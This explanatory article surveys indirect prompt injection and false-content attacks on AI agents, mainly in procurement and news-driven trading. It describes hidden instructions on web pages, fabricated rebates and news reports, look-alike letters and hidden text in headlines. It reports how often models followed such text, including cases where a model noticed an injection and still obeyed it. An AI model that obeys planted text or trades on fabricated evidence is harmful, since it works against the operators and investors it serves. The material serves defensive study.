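# How Injected Text Leads AI Agents to Wrong Decisions in Finance, Customer Support, Hiring, Security and Compliance

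## How text that an agent reads can change its decision

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads material, makes a decision and acts on it through tools such as an order system or a refund function. Companies now use agents to trade, approve refunds, rank job applicants, sort security alerts and check documents against rules. These agents read news, customer tickets, résumés, logs, contracts and policies. Such text is called retrieved content, whether the agent fetches it or someone provides it, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the decision.

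Indirect prompt injection means planting text in content that an agent will read so that the agent does what the attacker wants. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent reads, and doesn't need a password or to break into any system. In a direct injection, the user types the manipulative text into the model's input. The term "indirect prompt injection" dates to at least 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues used it in the title of a paper on applications built around language models.

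### One stream of text

A language model takes in text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Before each decision, the software around the model assembles this sequence, usually starting with the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent), followed by the task and then whatever the agent has retrieved so far. The software can add labels and dividers between the parts, but these are tokens too, so the model has to infer which words are instructions to follow and which are only material to consider.

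Developers train models to give the operator's words priority, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that a model will mistake other text for instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that instructions and data arrive in the same stream and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

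### Two suppliers

In an invented example, a purchasing agent has to buy 200 office chairs. The operator's rule is to choose the supplier with the lowest total cost among those that deliver within 14 days, and to record the reason. The agent opens the web pages of two suppliers, Alder and Birch. Alder charges €90 a chair and Birch €104, and both deliver in time. The agent orders from Alder for €18,000. This is the baseline decision, the one the agent makes on the same case without any planted text.

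Suppose Birch now adds a line to its page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI reader to recommend Birch whatever the price. The line enters the token sequence along with the prices. If the model treats it as an instruction, the agent orders from Birch and the company pays €2,800 too much. Planted text that tells an agent what to do is called instruction injection. Here the agent has broken the operator's rule, and anyone can see this by comparing the order with the two price lists.

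Suppose instead that Birch's page contains no instructions for the agent but falsely promises buyers a rebate of a quarter of the price after 90 days. The agent works out a net price of €78 a chair, or €15,600 in total, and orders from Birch. The rebate never arrives, and the company is again €2,800 worse off. The agent did what the operator asked, since it chose the lowest total cost on the evidence it had, and it recorded a reason that would be sound if the promise were true. This is called data injection, or information injection in some papers, and it means planting text that gives no instructions but supplies false or hidden evidence.

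An honest supplier could publish the same rebate sentence, so nobody can find the fault by studying the wording. Finding the fault requires corroboration, which means asking Birch's earlier customers or consulting another source that Birch does not control.

### The case for treating false content as an attack

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, bases a general argument on this difference and gives a similar pair of examples. In one, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and includes an instruction for the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. In the other, the website charges the same price but promises a 90% refund after three days. If that promise is false, Schlichtkrull calls the second example an "attack by content".

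The argument is that an agent has to let itself be persuaded by what it finds, since an agent that disregarded prices and refund terms could not shop. True and false claims look alike, and even human experts who judge deceit from wording do no better than chance. Filters that search for hidden commands therefore miss the problem. The agent must look for outside evidence and weigh the reliability of the source, as professional fact-checkers do. Provenance is a checkable record of who wrote a piece of content and how it reached the agent. It helps the agent judge the source, but it cannot settle whether a claim is true, even when it correctly identifies Birch as the author of Birch's page.

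Schlichtkrull also tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025. Each model acted as a research agent and decided whether to include misleading documents in a summary for its user. There were 60 documents, ten each on charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. On average the models accepted 88.6% of them, and they accepted those about fake charities almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the fewest, 61.7%. When Schlichtkrull supplied both a refutation and a warning about the source, the rates fell to between zero and 31.7%, depending on the model.

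The result supports the claim that models seldom object to false content unprompted. It is weaker evidence about the remedy, because the refutations were correct and ready-made, whereas Schlichtkrull puts the accuracy of current fact-checking systems on real claims at 60 to 65%. The paper also gives no pass rate for honest documents to compare with the 88.6%, so some of that figure may reflect models that pass on nearly anything.

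A false rebate is mostly ordinary fraud. A human buyer might have believed it too, and the company may have the same legal claim against Birch either way. But planted text can also be written to deceive only machines. Schlichtkrull points to fake listings on online marketplaces whose text warns people not to buy, which leaves only automated buyers to fall for them.

### Who writes, and what they want

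Whether a piece of text is an attack depends on its author and its reader as much as on its wording. Nakibly and Babo draw the line by who is harmed: hidden text counts as an attack if it is meant to turn somebody else's agent against its owner. A software project that tells its own agent to skip a report is configuring a tool. An outsider who writes the same words, to get a security check skipped, is attacking. In business settings the authors and their motives look roughly like this:

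| Setting | Who writes what the agent reads | What a dishonest writer stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | The public: anyone who can publish news or post online | A price move that pays off on a position already held |
| Customer support | The customer | A refund, or control of an account |
| Hiring | The applicant | A higher rank and an interview |
| Security monitoring | An intruder, whose actions leave text in the logs | An alert that nobody follows up |
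| Contracts and compliance | The counterparty | Approval of a document that breaks the rules |

Some writers can be much surer than others that an agent will read their text. A support agent must read the customer's ticket, and a hiring agent must read the résumé, but someone who posts a false story online can only hope that a trading agent picks it up.

### From a changed decision to a loss

Most experiments on this subject report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which planted text produces the effect that the study counts. Often that effect is any change from the baseline decision, so interpreting the rate requires knowing what the researchers counted and what would have happened without the planted text. Language models can give different answers to nearly identical inputs, and a rate that ignores this variation includes changes that the planted text did not cause. Chen,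 Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, had six open-weight models answer questions from two ordinary copies of the same web page, fetched minutes apart. Up to 25% of the answers differed materially, although neither copy had been manipulated.

A guard is a classifier or model that screens text for injection before the agent reads it. One measure of a guard is its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

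A change in the agent's decision does not necessarily cause a loss. A manager may refuse the order for Birch's chairs, or the accounts department may notice the price before paying. In many systems the agent only recommends and a person decides. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users accepted a product after its provider had added instructions to the product's text. The provider could change nothing else, and all the facts about the product stayed true. With GPT-5 as the agent, acceptance rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The agent did the persuading, since it knew the user's needs and the provider did not. The "users" were six language models, including GPT-5 itself, so the experiment shows that a steered recommendation can affect the final decision, but it does not measure how often real people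 would accept one.

A simple model keeps the steps apart. The expected loss per decision is

L = e × f × (1 − c) × h

where e is the chance that the agent meets planted text while making the decision, f the chance that the text then changes the decision, c the chance that someone or something catches the error in time, and h the average harm when nobody does.

For the chairs, suppose that one purchase in a hundred involves a planted page (e = 0.01), that planted text works three times in ten (f = 0.3), that checks catch four errors in five (c = 0.8) and that an uncaught error costs €2,800. Then the loss L is €1.68 per purchase, or €16,800 over 10,000 purchases. Raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the loss, as would halving f. The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms, which stricter checks may well increase.

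Exposure, e, depends on the setting. It can be very low when an agent searches a large collection. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that natural queries never brought up ordinary planted text in 11 standard test collections, while text built to be found came up nearly every time. In support or hiring, e is the share of customers or applicants who plant something, because the agent reads what every one of them submits. Laboratory attack success rates estimate only f, because the experimenters give the agent the planted text themselves, which fixes e at 1.

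The chance of catching the error depends on the type of injection. An overpriced order contradicts the price list on the day the agent places it, while a false rebate looks fine for 90 days. Harm also grows with the agent's powers, as Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. He said an agent that can only summarise is a low risk, but one that can make payments is a valuable target. An action limit directly reduces this harm by using ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the agent may do or how much it may move.

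People who plant text choose which cases to target, and they will prefer large orders that few people check. A company that multiplies its average order by its average error rate will therefore underestimate L.

### How common planted instructions are on the open web

Several groups tried to measure exposure to injected text in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the broadest count. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of the public archive Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injection. After reviewing the matches in groups or one by one, they counted 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

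More than half of the raw matches were harmless. Google had the same problem when it scanned the same archive. It reported in April 2026 that most hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. At a rate of eight injected pages in a million, a guard with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages.

Most planted instructions have little to do with business decisions. Site owners had written about four fifths of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. With results from two more search services, the collection grew to 15,387 instructions, some with several aims. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt, usually by making the model produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521,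 about a tenth, promoted a product, person or source, which is what Birch wanted. Thirteen were meant to steal data. Human visitors could not see 87% of the collection.

Few of these instructions worked when the researchers tested them. They gave 100 of the affected pages to 13 models, from families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT, and asked for summaries. When the pages were given as plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials overall, and small models did so in 8%. With the page's markup left in, the rate fell to about 1% or less, partly because some models couldn't handle the long inputs and failed to answer. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The trials tested only summarization, so they provide little evidence about how an agent with a payment tool would behave.

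Security companies report a more hostile mix from their own detection systems. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that irrelevant output made up 28.6% of aims, data destruction 14.2% and unauthorised transactions 6.2%. It did not say how many pages it had examined, so these shares cannot be used to calculate e. One case involved a decision that a company might delegate: a page selling military glasses at a fake discount carried 24 separate injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

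Google saw malicious cases of injected text on the web rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it gave no absolute numbers and considered most attempts crude. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. These attacks were better targeted than the average prank on the web. More than half targeted the project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied how the project worked. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

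Much of the text written for AI agents is not an attack. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned 217 million web responses for text in their headers, the technical lines a server sends before a page. The scan found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts.

Text meant to steer AI agents for commercial gain is often public. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues compared what popular sites serve to AI agents and to ordinary browsers, a difference that an archive like Common Crawl cannot show. Among the 4,705 distinct sites that allowed a valid comparison, only four served agents text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. One was a major news publisher, which served agents a bank's sponsored copy. But about 70 sites published a public file of instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to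 prefer over outside sources or which of its products to recommend. In a test on six open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, these instructions raised the share of answers that followed them by 6.9 percentage points. Telling the models to treat retrieved text as untrusted left the effect almost unchanged, at 6.7 points.

The web counts are a poor estimate of e for most of the settings in the table above. Tickets, logs and contracts rarely appear on public pages, and résumés need separate counts. The counts also exclude data injection. Birch's false rebate, for example, would match none of the 3,963 phrases, and a researcher would have to check whether Birch pays the rebate to find it.

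## False news and the trades it causes

Private investors can now let an AI agent trade for them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in 2026, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Investors want these agents to react to news faster than they could themselves. Trading is therefore a good setting for studying data injection, because a false report looks like the news the agent is supposed to use.

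### A single decision

Wang and Saxena's agent calls a language model once for each stock on each trading day. The call contains prices, volume, indicators calculated from them (such as moving averages), news as free text, and the agent's current position and available cash. The model returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which it would later take a profit or cut a loss. Its standing instructions are to follow the trend, so it leans towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and towards selling when the price is below them.

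In symbols, the decision is π(m, x), where m is the market data, x the news and π the agent. An attacker who adds a text a to the news turns this into π(m, x + a). The attack succeeds if

π(m, x + a) ≠ π(m, x).

The attacker can only post text somewhere the agent's news feed picks up. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or instructions, and cannot touch m.

Wang and Saxena count an attack as a success if it changes the action or the number of shares, even in a way the attacker did not want. Of the successes, 95.1% changed the action, and the rest changed the order by at least 67 shares. Random variation probably doesn't explain these changes, since 150 repeat runs without planted text all gave the baseline decision. But a changed decision does not always lead to a trade. The agent's instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, and the agent held no shares in the main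 runs, so a switch from hold to sell counted as a success even though there was nothing to sell.

### False reports and planted orders compared

The experiments covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla, Exxon Mobil and the chip maker Micron. The researchers ran the agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, because they judged that a private trader needs cheap, fast answers. For the main comparison, they used 25 pieces of false information, five for each of five ways of corrupting the news, and 20 pieces of text containing orders for the agent. They tested each piece ten times on each stock.

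| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false hard fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| Hand-picked evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague talk of a change in mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Claims of authority over the agent's role | 22.8% |
| Orders to replace its instructions | 16.9% |
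| Attempts to get round a trading rule | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| **All planted instructions** | **13.8%** |

False information changed 62% of decisions, while planted instructions changed 14%. This agent has no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended, and excluding them raises the rate for instructions to 16%. One kind of false information, the hand-picked evidence, also includes an instruction to decide on that evidence alone. Excluding it would raise the average for false information to 64%, so including it does not inflate the result.

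Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's goal. Injected text that tells the agent to drop its trading policy conflicts with the operator's instructions, and the agent usually follows the operator. A false report that police have arrested the chief executive creates no such conflict, because the operator wants the agent to treat news as evidence and trade on it. An agent that cancels a purchase after reading the report is doing its job. Birch's false rebate worked on the purchasing agent in the same way.

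The researchers did not test whether adding neutral text would also change the decision, and that effect can be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted articles in the news archive of a forecasting system built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which estimates the probability of events such as a company's insolvency. Among forecasts that had been below 50%, five articles written to favour neither outcome pushed 30% above that line, and five fabricated articles arguing for the event pushed 74% above it. If trading agents react similarly to neutral text, part of the 62% was not caused by the news being false.

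The size of the gap between false news and planted instructions also depends on the set-up. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a trading system in which several GPT-4.1 agents play different roles, using four stocks and Bitcoin over the first quarter of 2026. With a tenth of the news articles faked, the system switched to selling in 21.8% of the cases where it would otherwise have done something else, and to buying in 19.1%. With instructions added to a tenth of the social media posts, the rates were 29.8% and 24.0%. The differences between the two attacks are not statistically significant, but the results give no sign that false news is four times as strong. Planted instructions vary in quality, and 20 examples are too few to judge them as a class with much confidence.

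Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, slightly distorted real news and changed an agent's Bitcoin decision on 16 of 60 days in March and April 2023. The number fell to 11 when the agent also received a summary of past market data. Their attack also altered the agent's own prompt, which someone who can only post online could not do.

### Which events moved the agent

In a second test, Wang and Saxena sorted false reports by the event they faked. The test used 22 reports and 990 decisions, again with GPT-4o-mini.

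| Faked event | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 66.7% |
| Governance and insider dealing | 64.4% |
| Corporate actions, such as takeovers and share buybacks | 58.2% |
| Market structure, such as unusual options trading | 54.4% |
| Economic data and world politics | 48.9% |
| Earnings and analysts' opinions | 45.6% |
| Market mood | 25.6% |

The effects of individual reports varied widely around these averages. Among the reports on regulation, a rumour of export controls changed 87% of decisions, while one of a securities investigation changed only 29%.

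This test also recorded the direction of each changed decision, which partly addresses the concern about counting any change. Of 543 changes, 474 (87%) went in the direction the researchers intended. Another 60 were purchases the agent cancelled after bad news, which would also suit an attacker who wants less buying. Only nine went the wrong way. For reports about market mood, however, 52% of changes went as intended, so an attacker who spread vague pessimism could change the agent's decisions without controlling their direction.

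### Named sources and urgency

Two of the false facts in the main comparison, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. Ten runs on the same stock provide little more information than one, so Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the sample, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the share of stocks affected.

They then varied the wording of a claim about an executive's arrest. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the alleged arrest stayed in the text. Marking the report as unconfirmed cut success by 60 to 80%. The report's length made little difference. Because only the wording changed, this test also rules out the possibility that any added text would have had the same effect.

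Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to how credible a claim looks. Their evidence is narrow, because the wording test ran each claim on a single stock, five times per version. One phrase they treated as a source cue also mentioned a trading halt, which is itself news, so removing it removed some evidence as well as the style.

Other experiments found less sensitivity to such cues. Lu and Zhang labelled the same fabricated articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the outlets most common in the archive, and the forecast probabilities moved by about 0.21 whichever label they used. But they changed only the label, which may affect a model less than a source named inside the sentence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers as the trading study, tested how Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini responded to an alarming headline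 while holding 300 shares. The models sold in 77%, 100% and 100% of cases respectively, nearly always the whole position. The wording made little difference, so an operator can't count on a clumsy forgery failing.

Without any help, the agent usually checked whether a report was about the company it was deciding on. When a false report named a different company, only 7% of decisions changed. Adding other news did not protect the agent. On three stocks, false reports still worked every time, even among up to 240 other headlines. Those headlines were general market commentary and none of them denied the claim, so the effect of a quick denial remains untested.

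### About to hold or about to buy

How often the same planted text works can depend heavily on what the agent was going to do. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy.

Much of this follows from how the study counts success, which is as a change from the baseline decision. The fake panels signalled a rising price, so they could persuade an agent that planned no trade to buy, but an agent already about to buy only got another reason to do so, which shows up as no change. The 12% is therefore poor evidence of resistance. False hard facts changed 69% of decisions to hold and 100% of decisions to buy, because news of an arrest was enough to cancel a purchase that the real indicators supported.

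The same effect explains why good news seemed to influence the agents more than bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. Most of the agents had nothing to sell and already planned not to trade, so bad news could change few of their decisions.

Rates for stocks ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider range than across the kinds of false information. The ten stocks the agent had planned to hold averaged 68%, and the five it had planned to buy averaged 48%. But each stock had only one baseline decision, so this test can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of the agent's plans that day.

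When the agent already owned the stock, false reports changed none of its decisions, but it was going to sell anyway, so this is again weak evidence of resistance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides some of the missing evidence. In its test, Luna never traded on price changes alone, so its sales after a headline show that false news can also make an agent sell off stock it already holds.

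A cautious trading policy helped in some cases. Wang and Saxena found that, across five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions under an aggressive policy, 55% under a medium one and 28% under a conservative one. The reports never changed the conservative agent's decisions on the three stocks it was about to hold, but they changed 70% of its decisions on the two it was about to buy.

### Larger and newer models

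GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by 2026 standards, and a better one might be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena gave five of their strongest texts to two other OpenAI models, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. They used five stocks and ran each case three times.

| Model | False facts | Talk of mood | Fake indicators | Invented sources that agree | All five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
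| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the five texts were false facts, so these weigh double in the last column.

The researchers attribute GPT-4o's result to the larger model detecting that the fake indicators and invented sources contradicted real market data in the same input. Nothing in the input contradicted a false report of an arrest, so the false facts still worked. This explanation fits GPT-4o well, but GPT-5 followed the fake indicators in 60% of cases, so a stronger model doesn't reliably check them against the market data.

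GPT-5 did better on false facts. They changed none of its decisions on the two stocks it didn't hold, but they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on three stocks it already held. GPT-5 may have doubted the reports about the first two stocks, or it may have done nothing because it had no shares to sell.

In all these tests, the researchers placed the planted text at the end of the news under a marker that identified it as adversarial, which no attacker would do. They therefore ran another test on four models from three companies, using 12 false reports and three stocks (Apple, Tesla and Nvidia). Each model saw the reports with the marker and then as ordinary headlines at the top of the news.

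| Model | Labelled as adversarial | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune to false reports with the label, but without it they changed nearly half its decisions. An operator who had seen only the labelled results would have chosen Claude as the safe model and greatly overestimated its safety. The label and the position of the text changed together, so it is unclear from this test which made the difference. The 12 reports were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are for strong attacks rather than typical ones.

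The label probably makes the main figure of 62% too low for GPT-4o-mini. It is unclear whether the gap between false news and planted instructions is also too small, because Wang and Saxena tested only false news without the label. Planted instructions might also have been more effective without it.

Models also differ in how readily they treat a news item as important. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested whether agents could separate new information that affects a company's value from stale, trivial or misleading news, using 656 items. The estimated false positive rate ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best agent matched all the experts' labels on 52.4% of items. An agent that reacts to fewer irrelevant items is harder for a careless attacker to mislead, but this protects it less against a false report that would matter if it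 were true.

### Several agents in place of one

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements, each ending with the same trader, on eight stocks with one text of each of the five kinds:

- In the linear pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In the star pipeline, three analysts look separately at the company's finances, its price chart and market sentiment. An aggregator combines their reports for the trader.
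- In the debate pipeline, three analysts form a view, exchange arguments over two rounds and hand the full record to the trader.

| System | False facts | Mood | Hand-picked evidence | Fake indicators | Agreeing sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 38% | 62% | 88% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear | 12% | 3% | 47% | 28% | 53% | 28% |
| Star | 12% | 0% | 20% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
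| Debate | 100% | 20% | 88% | 78% | 88% | 74% |

The table compares every system with the single agent's baseline decision, so a pipeline that rarely traded would look safe. To check for this, the researchers compared each pipeline with its own baseline decision, and the averages became 31% for the linear pipeline, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate. Without planted text, the star and the single agent each traded one stock in eight, which is too few to reveal a modest difference in how often they trade.

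None of the three arrangements removed the false story, which appeared in the output of an analyst or another intermediate agent in every run. The arrangements differed in the form in which the story reached the trader. In the star, the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' separate assessments and the real indicators, then passed a hedged summary to the trader, which usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts read one another's views and repeated the story until the record showed three analysts in agreement. The trader took this as confirmation, although all three opinions came from one post.

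A further test on six stocks supports the idea that apparent agreement is persuasive in itself. Adding a false claim that analysts were unanimous raised the attack's success rate from 83% to 100% against a single agent, and from 97% to 100% against the debate, where it had little room to rise.

The star's result may not be typical of its design. One of the systems that Na and colleagues tested is similar: three analysts cover prices, news and social media, and one agent weighs their reports. With GPT-4.1, false news produced the sale the attacker wanted in 5.6% of cases and the purchase in 23.6%. With the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, the rates were 16.7% and 66.7%.

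Na and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the analysts. With GPT-4.1, false news almost never produced a sale (0.7%) but produced a purchase in 44.2% of cases. On 44.6% of the days in question, at least one of the unaffected analysts already favoured buying, so one misled analyst completed the majority. A vote protects the system only when the unaffected analysts agree. Even so, all the multi-agent designs did better than a single GPT-4.1 agent when the attacker wanted a purchase. Averaged over three kinds of attack, they made the purchase in 29.1% to 48.1% of cases, depending on the design, compared with 70.2% for the single agent.

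### What a filter can learn from one item

Wang and Saxena argue that a guard cannot screen out false news well if it sees only the text of one item. As with Birch's rebate, a false report of an arrest can read just like a true one, down to the kind of source it names.

A standard inequality makes the point exact. Let P describe how the features that the guard examines are distributed among false reports, and Q how they are distributed among true reports of the same kind. Then for any such guard

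detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of texts. If the two distributions are identical, the distance is zero, and a guard that catches 90% of false reports also blocks 90% of true ones. If the distance is 0.1, a guard that catches half the false reports must block at least 40% of the true ones. The wording test suggests that the distance is small where it matters most, because the named sources and urgent phrasing that made the false report work are normal in real breaking news.

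A case from 2025 shows the problem without any AI. On 7 April, headlines suggested that President Trump might pause new tariffs for 90 days for every country except China. Stocks swung by 8% in about half an hour, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). The White House called the reports "fake news". Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China, according to Sherman's *Flip flop* (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A guard that had learned to reject the first headline would also have rejected the real announcement.

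WGBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces how the claim went from posts on X to the television channel CNBC, and how Reuters then published it citing CNBC. An agent that counted outlets on the Monday would have found a broadcaster and a news agency reporting the same false claim, but reports corroborate a claim only if each outlet has checked it separately.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fourteen language models could detect false financial news. It used 1,826 pairs of paragraphs, one genuine and one with a small alteration, such as a changed figure or a reversed trend. When the models were given a single paragraph and had to say whether it was genuine, the best, DeepSeek-reasoner, was right 53.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 45.7% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. When the models were given both versions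 and had to name the kind of alteration, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 scored about 97%. The second task is easier because one version is certain to be altered and the original is there for comparison, but the results show that the models could interpret the paragraphs and lacked something to compare them with in the first task.

Newer models have the same difficulty with whole articles. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026), models that saw an article alone could not tell fabricated news from genuine news. When a forecasting system retrieved news once, the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts made after the attack, and 60% of decisions flipped. In deployed systems, where the fake was one of about 22 passages, 39% to 46% of decisions flipped. The other articles reduced the fake's effect but did not lead the systems to treat it as suspect.

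As Wang and Saxena state, the main limit of their argument is that it applies only to a guard that reads one item and has no other information. A guard that can check the source, consult an independent feed or compare the report with market data has information that the text lacks. The argument also does not cover planted instructions, which a guard can often recognize because they address the agent.

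A text may also show signs of how it was produced, even when nothing in it shows whether it is true. Lu and Zhang tested a guard based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written articles tend to be predictable, and the guard removed all the fabricated ones at a false positive rate of 5%. After the researchers made a simple change to how they generated the articles, it caught only 31%. Such a guard would also tend to block genuine news that reporters wrote with AI.

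The same reasoning raises a doubt about the star pipeline. Its analysts had only the news feed and the market data, so they could not check an arrest any better than the single agent could. If the star holds back on a false report, it may well hold back on a true one that has not yet affected the price. Wang and Saxena report a false positive rate near zero for the star, but they measured it on an ordinary news feed and did not test the star on genuine breaking news. An investor in a news-trading agent would want to see that test before adopting the design.

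## Portfolio losses and effects on the market

A changed trade costs money only if the market then moves against it. Suppose the agent would have held b dollars of a stock, but holds a dollars after reading planted text. If the stock returns r before the agent closes the position, the attack changes the investor's result by

D = (a − b) × r − k

where k is the extra cost of trading, such as fees. An attacker who posts false news can influence a, but r depends on the market. If a false report makes an agent buy $16,000 of a stock it would otherwise have ignored, and the stock happens to rise by 3%, the investor gains $480 before costs.

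Over many trades, such gains and losses tend to cancel out unless something makes one outweigh the other. If the agent's own decisions were better than chance, it loses that advantage by acting on false news. Frequent trading adds to k. A false report can also fool enough other traders to move the price, and then the agent buys after the jump and still holds the stock when the price falls back. The portfolio experiments below replayed historical prices, which the false news could not affect. They leave out this last effect, so they probably understate the damage from a widely believed hoax.

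### A month of fake news

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of trading agent on real prices from one October. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. The free-form agent chose which tools to use and when, while the fixed-pipeline agent always moved from analysis to decision to order. For the fake-news runs, the researchers replaced news and social media posts about some stocks with coordinated stories of crises and breakthroughs.

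| Agent and news | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Most money in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, no news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39% |
| Free-form, real news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 80% |
| Free-form, fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77% |
| Fixed pipeline, fake news | 5.83% | 0.99% | 19% |

With fake news, the free-form agent earned about $317 less than with real news and $128 less than with none, but it still made a profit. Real news had already made it take bigger risks, at one point holding 80% of its money in a single stock. When so much depends on one or two stocks, a month's return is partly luck, and the paper gives only one return for each condition. The runs also left out fees and the difference between the expected and actual price of each trade.

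Yan and colleagues describe the fixed-pipeline agent's 5.83% return under attack as close to its clean baseline. However, they report no run of this agent with real news, and its clean runs elsewhere in the paper returned only 0.91% and 0.99%. The return under attack was about six times as high, so these results don't show that the agent's fixed stages protected it from false news. On average, the agent had only 27% of its money in the market, which limited its possible losses even if false news misled it.

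### Attacks from inside the operator's system

The largest losses in the same paper came from changes to the operator's own prompt or records, which someone who can only publish news cannot make. The free-form agent's return fell from 7.81% to 0.89% when the researchers reversed the directional cues in its prompt, and to 1.88% when its record of past trades contained false entries.

Another attack falsified what each agent saw when it checked its holdings. The fixed-pipeline agent always saw shares to sell, so it kept selling and built up a large bet on falling prices. The market rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money. The free-form agent always saw that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying it. Its return rose to 9.83%, higher than in the run without an attack. These results are a reason to protect an agent's records, but they don't measure the losses caused by false news.

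Liu and colleagues attacked a Bitcoin agent with distorted news and changes to its prompt, altering 16 of its 60 daily decisions. The attack still altered 14 without the prompt changes, so the distorted news accounted for most of the effect.

### One altered day in fourteen months

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measures how much one day of altered headlines costs a trading system over a longer period. In the system, a language model only matches each headline to a company and scores its tone. A fixed formula then combines the recent scores with a price forecast to determine whether to trade. The system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. Without an attack, it returned 19.22% using FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text.

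The researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day, ran the system over the full 14 months, and repeated this for every stock and day with news. They used two methods that human readers would not notice. One replaced letters in a company's name with look-alikes, which kept the model from recognising the company, so the system missed genuine news about it. The other added hidden text that made headlines seem negative.

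Look-alike letters lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or about $36,700, and hidden text lowered it by 3.18 points. The largest drop from either method was 17.7 points. In the best case for the investor, look-alike letters raised the return by 4.58 points. These returns cover the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls them annual.

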